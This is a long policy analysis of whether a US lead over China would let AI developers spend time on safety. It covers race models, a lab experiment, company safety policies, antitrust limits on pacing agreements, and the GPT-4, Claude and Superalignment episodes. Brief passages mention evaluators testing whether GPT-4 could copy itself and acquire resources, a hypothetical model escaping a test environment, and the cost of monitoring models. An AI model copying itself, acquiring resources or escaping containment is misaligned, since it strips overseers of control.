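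The model simplifies a good deal. Teams choose once, so they cannot slow down and speed up again later. They can go faster only by cutting precautions. The winner gets the same prize whether it wins narrowly or easily, so a leader gains nothing by extending its lead.

In the model, a team with no rivals always chooses total safety, because competition is the only reason to cut corners. The model therefore assumes premise 4 of the argument for a safety margin, that the leader will choose to give up part of its lead. It shows that a lead would help a leader that wants to be careful, but not whether the leader would want to be.

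### Two firms that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that is slower than a firm's top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only once the more capable firm goes beyond what is known to be safe, and the risk may grow as it goes further. Before a disaster, each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

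Firms that care only about profit may accept a high risk of disaster. Suppose both firms' profits would grow 20 percent a year if both raced, and safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. If they slowed to the pace of safety knowledge, their profits would grow 10 percent a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms are better off racing unless racing brings a constant disaster risk of about 10 percent or more a year. They would slow down at a lower risk if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

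Even when both firms would be better off pacing, one of them might break away. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that falls behind then races until it catches up, so its rival's advantage is temporary. Whether this is enough to deter a firm depends on the danger:

- When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not.
- When the risk is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm does what it expects the other to do, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.
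- When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. But the firms may still race even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as they can.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead goes some distance beyond what is known to be safe, then stops until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up, clearly using its lead for safety. In the racing equilibrium, the leader goes at full speed however far ahead it is. So a lead gives a firm time to wait, but it waits only if the technology is dangerous enough and, at intermediate levels of danger, only if the firms expect restraint from each other.

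Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But the two firms in their model have the same top speed, so it can't represent a lasting advantage in compute. They also assume that each step forward raises a firm's profits by the same percentage, however far ahead the firm is, so the model leaves out the extra temptation of a decisive advantage that is close.

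Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities until they release them. A longer delay before release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes breaking away more attractive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safer when they know less, but those teams choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's firms restrain each other by responding, so each has to see what the other is doing.

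Withholding finished models from the public is one of the easiest ways to spend a lead on safety, but it makes American capabilities harder for China to judge. If the United States wanted China to slow down as well, it would need another way to show what its companies had built, such as letting inspectors test unreleased models.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A lead can make the leader more careful only if the leader was hurrying because of its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much of the hurry is due to rivals. The model covers three evenly matched companies in the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use for making its AI more capable.

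When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the risk of catastrophe is 4.1 percent.

Gan divides the incentive to race into three parts: companies prefer to be paid sooner, each bears only some of the danger its own speed creates, and each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Gan adds up the monthly danger of catastrophe over the whole period, and the 75 percent risk corresponds to a total of about 1.39. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower this total by 0.083, which cuts the chance of catastrophe by only about two percentage points. Impatience can justify giving up only 0.0025 of that 0.083. Because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, impatience has three times as much influence on its decision, which raises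 the figure to 0.0075. The contest for the prize accounts for the other 0.075 or so.

However, Gan didn't observe the strength of the contest. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then set the contest's strength to produce that result. If real companies do this for another reason, such as customer demand, Gan would be wrong to attribute it to the contest. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk are judgments that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

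The contest's share also depends on how Gan calculates it. If Gan removes the contest before making companies bear the full danger they create, this closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The average over both orders is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Rivalry is still a large part of the incentive in all these versions, as supporters of a safety margin would expect.

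Nobody in Gan's main scenario has a lead, but the fitted strength of the contest gives a rough idea of what a lead would do. The table applies that strength to two competitors, using the standard formula for this type of contest. These calculations are illustrative and are not results from Gan's paper.

| Lead | Chance of winning | What one more month of lead adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 percent | 1.9 percentage points |
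| 7 months | 63 percent | 1.7 percentage points |
| 24 months | 86 percent | 0.9 percentage points |

A seven-month lead removes less than a tenth of the incentive to gain another month, while a two-year lead removes about half. On these figures, Amodei's two-year lead would noticeably relieve the pressure to race, but the current US lead would not. The incentive falls as the lead grows because the prize stays the same size, and it might not fall at all if the prize grew with the lead.

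Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for every company. If one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only partway to that pace. In the model, audits that leave companies free to choose their own speed don't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

Extra compute may not make a company more careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner on average, but whether it arrives more safely depends on the size of the market. Above a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This suggests that a company with far more chips than it needs to stay ahead might not devote all the extra ones to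 safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety toward speed. But *Competitively irresponsible* (2025), an earlier paper by one of them, Polborn, finds the opposite. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All the competitors end up equally active even if some want the prize much more than others, and the most reckless one determines how active they can all be. So the effect of the number of competitors depends on the model, and a cautious company may have to match a reckless one.

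### How a gap changes the side that is behind

A lead also affects the country that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states trying to master a technology that would give one of them a decisive advantage. Each state learns more over time, partly by luck. It can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster is worse for both states than losing, but losing hurts more when enmity between them is high.

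In one of their numerical examples, a state that uses the most powerful version it can build has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the state behind catches up first, it can get the same performance with a 1 percent risk, because it understands that version better. So catching up can make it more careful.

The state behind cuts corners if enmity is high, meaning it would hate to lose, and its inferior technology is still good enough to have a real chance of winning. A gap is then more dangerous than a tie, and the leader may take more risks as well, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. Otherwise the state behind waits, and a gap is safer than a tie.

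China's position is somewhere between these cases. Its developers are only about seven months behind and have good models, so they probably wouldn't give up. But China's main AI plan doesn't mention superintelligence, which suggests that Beijing may not yet think losing a race to build it would be a catastrophe. If Beijing came to think so, a modest American lead could be riskier than a very small or very large one. Controls that widened the lead from seven months to twelve might leave China desperate but still able to compete.

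Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a reason to help or hinder either side. Lower enmity never increases the risk in their model, so they think building trust may be more effective. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), studies a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the two states can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

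Stafford and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that safety research always lowers the risk. If a powerful technology becomes somewhat safer, states may use it when they would otherwise have waited. In an example with fairly low enmity, two states always use their most powerful versions once the risk of disaster from each use is below about 17 percent. Above 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither does. Safety research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though a much larger improvement would make it less likely. A leader that spent three months making a dangerous model slightly safer could lose the benefit by releasing it sooner than it otherwise would have.

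### What people did in a laboratory race

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people take more risks when they fall behind. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play competing companies in a technology race. They analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more whatever the other player did:

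| Your choice | Competitor plays Safe | Competitor plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half that for a tie. But a winner could lose everything in a "setback", and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

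The hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time when the maximum risk was either 60 or 90 percent, and 64 percent when it was 10 percent. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict what they did.

The competitor's previous move was the strongest predictor of what a participant would play next. Participants had about twice the odds of playing Unsafe if their competitor had just done so. This fits the idea that companies cut corners because their rivals do.

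The evidence that being behind matters is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. For example, if participants who were level chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time, those one step behind would choose it 57 percent of the time and those one step ahead 43 percent. But this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers didn't account for first-round choices. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead was slightly in the opposite direction. Simpler analyses that averaged over all situations found no clear effect. The paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than the data justify.

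The game's rules also limit how well its results apply to export controls. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the competitor, so the leaders were partly people who were already more willing to take risks. Export controls, however, would give a country a lead without its companies having to sacrifice safety. Because only winners could suffer a setback, a player with no hope of winning could choose Unsafe at no risk. But a Chinese developer that lost control of a dangerous AI would harm China too, even if an American company was ahead.

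The stakes were also tiny, and participants represented companies that answered to no shareholders or governments. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that real races involve many competitors and risks to the rest of society. An experiment that gave some participants a head start at random would better test whether a lead makes people careful.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game. The models responded differently to being ahead or behind, and models that could repeat the rules correctly sometimes lost track of the state of the race. Their choices also changed when the researchers described the same game differently. For now, experiments with AI models are therefore a poor substitute for experiments with people.

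### When a lead would make the leader careful

The prediction that a lead produces caution depends most on what the leader would do without a rival. Armstrong and colleagues assume it would take every precaution. With a small change to their model, making a safe win worth more the faster the leader goes, it would not. Suppose the leader's expected payoff is *s* × (1 + 2 × (1 − *s*)), where *s* is its safety level and also its probability of avoiding disaster. Total safety is then worth 1, and a safety level of 0.75 is worth 1.125, the maximum. The leader will accept a 25 percent risk of disaster even with nobody close behind, and a larger lead won't reduce that risk.

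A lead should make the leader more careful if it was cutting corners mainly for fear of losing and would gain little by extending its advantage. The leader also has to believe that the danger is real and that a disaster would harm it too. And the lead has to be over the competitor the leader fears most, which may not be Chinese.

Even then, the total risk could rise if the follower became more reckless. Suppose that with the two sides level, the first powerful AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. When one side leads, it takes enough care to cut its own risk to 10 percent, and it has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. The lead then lowers the total risk unless the follower's risk rises above 60 percent. But if the leader has only a 60 percent chance of finishing first, the lead raises the total risk once the follower's risk passes 35 percent.

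## Whether a national lead lets any one company slow down

Export controls hold back Chinese companies, but an American developer's closest competitor is usually another American developer. The United States might therefore be able to slow down and stay ahead even if no single American company could.

### How long first place lasts

The seven-month American lead is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, and the best American model keeps changing. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score on Epoch's capabilities index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model held first place for about seven weeks. Apart from GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, at just over three months.

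These figures count every model that set a record, including those that beat their own company's record. Globaia, a website that charts the same index by company, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead has passed from one company to another. Since Claude 3 Opus, this has happened about every two and a half to three months, which is still less than half the length of the American lead over China.

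Time in first place is a rough measure of a company's lead. Some of the changes in first place are really ties, because Epoch's scores have margins of error of several points. The company in second place may also be testing a better model internally, in which case the apparent leader is behind without knowing it.

### What happens to a company that stops alone

Suppose an American company, A, is seven weeks ahead of another American company, B, and 30 weeks ahead of the best Chinese company. All three advance at the same speed. A's researchers find a problem they don't understand, so A stops training for 13 weeks. B catches up after seven weeks and is six weeks ahead by the time A starts again. The Chinese company is still 17 weeks behind A.

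| Who stops for 13 weeks | A compared with B | Best American company compared with the Chinese one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 weeks ahead | 30 weeks ahead |
| Only A | 6 weeks behind | 23 weeks ahead |
| A and B | 7 weeks ahead | 17 weeks ahead |

If tighter export controls had put the Chinese company 60 weeks behind at the start, every figure in the last column would be 30 weeks higher, but A would still finish six weeks behind B.

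A's stop also does little to slow AI development as a whole. It delays the most advanced models by seven weeks, the time B takes to catch up, whether A stops for 13 weeks or for a year. Anthropic has made the same point about itself, writing in a passage quoted by Lawfare that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public discussion it thinks is missing.

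Losing first place can be expensive. Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially in the summer of 2026 to go public at valuations of $1 trillion or more, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race" (eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). Some safety measures also cost money for as long as a company uses them. Sam Altman warned in August 2026 that monitoring OpenAI's models could take about 20 percent as much computing as running them, TechSpot reported. A competitor that didn't monitor its models could use that computing for customers or research.

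But companies also recover from losing first place, as the frequent changes in Epoch's index show. A company that expects to be second for a few weeks several times a year may not lose much by stopping for a month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause, but how long such efforts last will depend partly on market pressure, according to the article. So competition at home probably doesn't rule out short stops. But it makes the six months that Amodei once imagined much harder for one company to give up, even with a bigger lead over China.

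### What OpenAI wrote about careless competitors

Companies have put some of this reasoning into their safety frameworks, the published rules on what safeguards different capabilities require. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). Fortune (2025) reported that this statement drew criticism.

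The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, is narrower than the announcement. It applies when another company develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in an area the framework tracks, such as biological weapons. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area, but only if:

- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
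- it will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment"; and
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. If a competitor's chatbot will explain to anyone how to make a pathogen, a terrorist whom ChatGPT refuses can use that chatbot instead. This reasoning makes sense for misuse but much less for loss of control. If a competitor runs a model that might escape, that does not make it safer for OpenAI to run one too.

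A developer can trigger the provision whether or not it is ahead. A Chinese company seven months behind could do so by releasing an unprotected model, and so could a small American company. Export controls make the Chinese release less likely, because a company with fewer chips takes longer to reach a dangerous capability, but they do not make the American release less likely. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is also weak if that developer has almost no safeguards.

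### When Anthropic promises to wait

Anthropic's rules once included a promise not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable, as summarized in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The promise made no mention of competitors. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause if the necessary safeguards weren't ready in time.

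In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new version says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

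Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model." It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

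The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that its own risks are contained. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

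None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, which is when a delay might matter most. American competitors also count under the first promise, so if Anthropic were two years ahead of every Chinese developer but seven weeks ahead of OpenAI, it would probably not have to wait for long, if at all. Anthropic does not say how many weeks make a lead "significant." If it wanted to stay one month ahead, a company with a seven-week lead could delay for less than three weeks.

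A lead over China could still help bring about the second situation, because fewer competitors would have to be careful. Suppose three American companies and one Chinese company are about to build highly capable models. In this hypothetical case, with made-up chances, each American company has an 80 percent chance of showing that its risks are contained, and the Chinese company has a 20 percent chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that all four succeed is about 10 percent. If export controls delay the Chinese company by two years, only the three American companies need to succeed, and the chance rises to 51 percent. A national lead could therefore support caution without giving any one company a long lead of its own.

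After readers questioned the wording of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. This leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment at a time when a competitor may be about to overtake it.

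The old promise was also less firm than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar ones. So the rewrite may have changed outsiders' expectations more than it changed what Anthropic would do.

The clause about a significant lead counts both for and against the argument about export controls. It is a frontier developer's written promise to use a lead for safety, which is better evidence for premise 4 than a speech. But the promise applies only if the developer is ahead of everyone, and a lead over China meets only part of that condition.

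### What one law could do

Amodei has suggested a single law for all Western companies, which would remove the penalty a company faces if it slows down alone. In the earlier example, if a law makes A and B both stop for 13 weeks, A keeps its position relative to B, and the United States is still 17 weeks ahead of China. The lead over China then limits how long the companies can wait, as the argument for a safety margin requires.

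A voluntary agreement works only if every company near the frontier joins. If A and B stop for 13 weeks while a third company, ten weeks behind A, carries on, it ends up three weeks ahead of A. Meta might be such a company, because Mark Zuckerberg responded to the calls for a slowdown without endorsing them. According to Clubic, he thinks companies already have good reason to fix their models' behavior because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

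OpenAI promises in its Charter, a statement of its principles, that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). This could also give a leading company room to slow down, because it would no longer have to worry about a second-placed company that had joined it. But OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor deserved its help, which would be much harder for a company with shareholders than for a research group.

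Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress." He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

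By 2026, companies already had to obey some AI safety laws. In May, OpenAI published an account of how its practices fit with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with SB 53, one of the bills whose cost Alexander estimated. Neither the code nor the law limits how fast a company may improve its models. In September, OpenAI backed four more California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people, and biological threats. As OpenAI describes them, these bills wouldn't limit that pace either. Six technology companies signed a White House accord that month, but it is voluntary.

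### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Without a law that orders a slowdown, companies would have to arrange one among themselves, which could violate American antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such a deal, warns that courts could treat it under the Sherman Act as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which encourages joint research, gives only partial protection. Companies would also have to consider their duties to shareholders and the risk of private lawsuits.

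Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the companies had trapped themselves by talking about slowing down, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the companies could have agreed on safety procedures and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe ultimately increase output and are lawful.

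The European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on reducing emissions, they also agreed not to do better than the law required. The carmakers agreed to hold back a benefit to the public, whereas AI companies would be agreeing to take more care. But a common safety standard could become a similar deal if the companies also agreed not to exceed it.

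In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may work together and did not replace them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained about this and asked for explicit protection for work on AI safety and security. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in February 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). By July they had received public comments but issued no guidance (*The “Safety” Cartel*).

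In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because together these could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk to them (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

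Lehane can be right about talks while Amodei is right about a slowdown. A 2014 government statement permits companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls it a useful model for sharing safety information. But the statement does not clearly cover agreements about the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates. Anthropic would probably face little antitrust risk for telling OpenAI how one of its models escaped from a test environment, but the two companies might face more if they agreed not to start their next training runs until March.

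Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance how it views a proposed collaboration, and it responds with a "business review letter" (ProMarket). Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting." Such a letter would not prevent a customer or smaller competitor from suing, so the surest protection would be an act of Congress. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. In mid-October, lawyers were still debating whether companies needed an exemption, and the Justice Department was reportedly only considering new guidance.

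A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would avoid most of this difficulty, because a company that obeys the law isn't making a deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that would never have joined an agreement.

### How anyone would check

Each company would need to know that the others had slowed down, and the most important evidence is inside their data centers. Amodei has promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic to provide this kind of evidence. They would have access similar to an employee's, inspect training as well as finished models, and report incidents. Evaluators at Anthropic can't see what its competitors are doing, so the promise helps with a joint slowdown only if the other companies have evaluators too. Amodei has asked governments to require this of other frontier companies.

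The evaluators would also need a rule to enforce, and a speed limit for AI is difficult to write. Anthropic has tried to define something similar, the point at which AI doubles the speed of AI progress. Its first version, in February 2026, referred to models that could compress two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that this meant the progress of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers. In July it revised the definition again, partly to settle how it applies when AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

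A limit on compute would be easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity they use. In an example from Anthropic's July policy, compute and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold a year, for ninefold growth in total. If a law froze compute and methods kept improving at the same rate, total growth would fall to threefold a year, which is half the usual speed because ninefold growth is two threefold steps. If China continued at full speed, the United States would lose half a month of its lead every month, and a seven-month lead would last 14 months.

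## What leading developers did with their time from 2022 to 2025

The two longest known delays that American developers made for safety between 2022 and 2025 both began before October 2022, when the United States announced its first broad controls on AI chips. After that, the United States tightened the controls, but developers shortened their tests and broke a large promise.

### Two models held back in 2022

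Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and changed course once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude launched in March 2023, according to NDTV, about four months after OpenAI's ChatGPT.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure how safe it was, and because it didn't want to "kick off a race." In a February 2026 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said Anthropic waited until someone else released a similar model, and that the world "probably gained a few months." He thinks Anthropic lost the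 lead in consumer AI by waiting.

This episode came closer than any other from these years to spending a lead on safety. Anthropic had a better model than any the public could use, held it back, and lost money by doing so. But it delayed a release, and nothing it has published shows that it also slowed development of its next model. Its lead was also only over public products. Amodei told the podcast that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. One of them was presumably OpenAI, which finished training GPT-4 that August.

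Anthropic stopped waiting when its lead had shrunk, as we would expect if the argument for a safety margin were right. But a simpler explanation is that Anthropic was waiting partly to avoid starting a race, and waiting no longer achieved much once the race had started after ChatGPT.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. In it, OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. More than 50 outside experts helped it look for dangerous behavior. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more requests for forbidden content, and the released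 version was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to them.

Some of this work simply made a better product. In its launch announcement, quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI said the six months had produced its best results so far on factual accuracy and on making the model easier to steer. The company also used GPT-4 internally during the wait, for example to grade answers in the model's own safety training. Some people outside OpenAI used the model before its March launch, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to its first users five weeks earlier, already ran on GPT-4.

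OpenAI says one reason for the six months was its fear that a race would lower safety standards and speed up AI development. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the launch would affect these risks. They predicted that delaying another six months would reduce the acceleration, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI was ahead of every public competitor but launched in March anyway.

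The section on racing in OpenAI's system card doesn't name China. It lists "existing formal export control agreements" among the things that could accelerate AI development, without explaining how. So OpenAI may have seen export controls as a possible cause of racing when others were starting to defend them as a way to slow down safely.

In the autumn of 2022, two American companies were each holding back a model that was better than anything the public could use. OpenAI was keeping GPT-4 private for safety testing, but on November 30 it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older, weaker model. That release started a race among AI developers while GPT-4 was still private.

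Google became less cautious soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had already built a chatbot called LaMDA but kept it from the public, partly because of what it might say. Google's managers responded to ChatGPT by declaring a "code red," and The New York Times reported in January 2023 that the company planned to speed up its reviews of new AI products and reconsider how much risk it would accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. Supporters of a safety margin would expect this from a company that suddenly had a rival, though a bigger lead over China would not have helped, since the rival was in San Francisco.

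### How developers answered the pause letter

In an open letter published on March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it asked governments to impose one if the companies could not agree quickly. No leading developer announced such a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

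On April 5, 2023, OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety*. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Opens Up Against AI Safety* presented the post as a reply to the letter, although the post does not mention it. OpenAI said that it had already waited more than six months to release GPT-4 and that future models might need longer. But it argued that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models because they follow instructions better. If so, a pause in training would delay some safety work.

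OpenAI also wanted effective global governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead." It did not name China, or any other competitor.

Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. There is no evidence that OpenAI would have started sooner if the letter had not requested a pause. GPT-4 had come out almost three years after GPT-3, so a gap of some months between large projects would have been normal.

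Anthropic had set out its position two weeks before the letter. It argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in the largest models, and that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. It planned to commit to developing models beyond certain capabilities only if it could meet safety standards. This led to its scaling policy that September. Amodei has since said that a pause in 2023 made little sense.

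A developer that reasons this way expects falling behind to hurt safety as well as its finances. That makes it harder to predict how the developer would use a longer lead. It might use the extra time to study its current model, or it might decide that safety research needs a bigger model.

Nobody beat GPT-4 on Epoch's index for about a year, so OpenAI could have stopped training for six months starting in the spring of 2023 and kept first place. But it could not have known this at the time, because Google was working on a competing model and OpenAI could not see how good it was. A developer has to decide whether to pause based on the lead it believes it has, which may be much shorter than the lead researchers measure later.

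### What became of the 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes the company warning at the time that such systems could lead to human extinction. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

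Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company never came close to keeping that promise. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that it received much less than 20% in the quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published one paper, about using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the six said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

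One of his sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. By the earlier conversion, moving 20 percent of all compute to safety would set capabilities back about a month, 5 percent about a week, and 1 or 2 percent one to three days.

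The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if the company kept its promise in full, safety's guaranteed share would shrink as its total compute grew. If that total grew fourfold a year, the share would fall to 5 percent after one year and little more than 1 percent after two.

According to Tech Brew, a later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's actual share at about 1 or 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That might fit the least generous reading of the pledge, but OpenAI disbanded the team before the fourth year. This happened in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and about 25 people remained. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

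The timing counts against the argument that a lead produces caution. OpenAI had already promised to move compute to safety, and it had the best public model for about seven of the team's ten months. If a lead were enough to make a company move compute, those months were a good time to do it. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had existed from the start. The other five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and employees forced the board to bring him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the person best able to argue for its budget.

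Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Each chip OpenAI gave Leike's team was one it could not use to serve ChatGPT's customers. None of the explanations Kahn reports involves a Chinese competitor.

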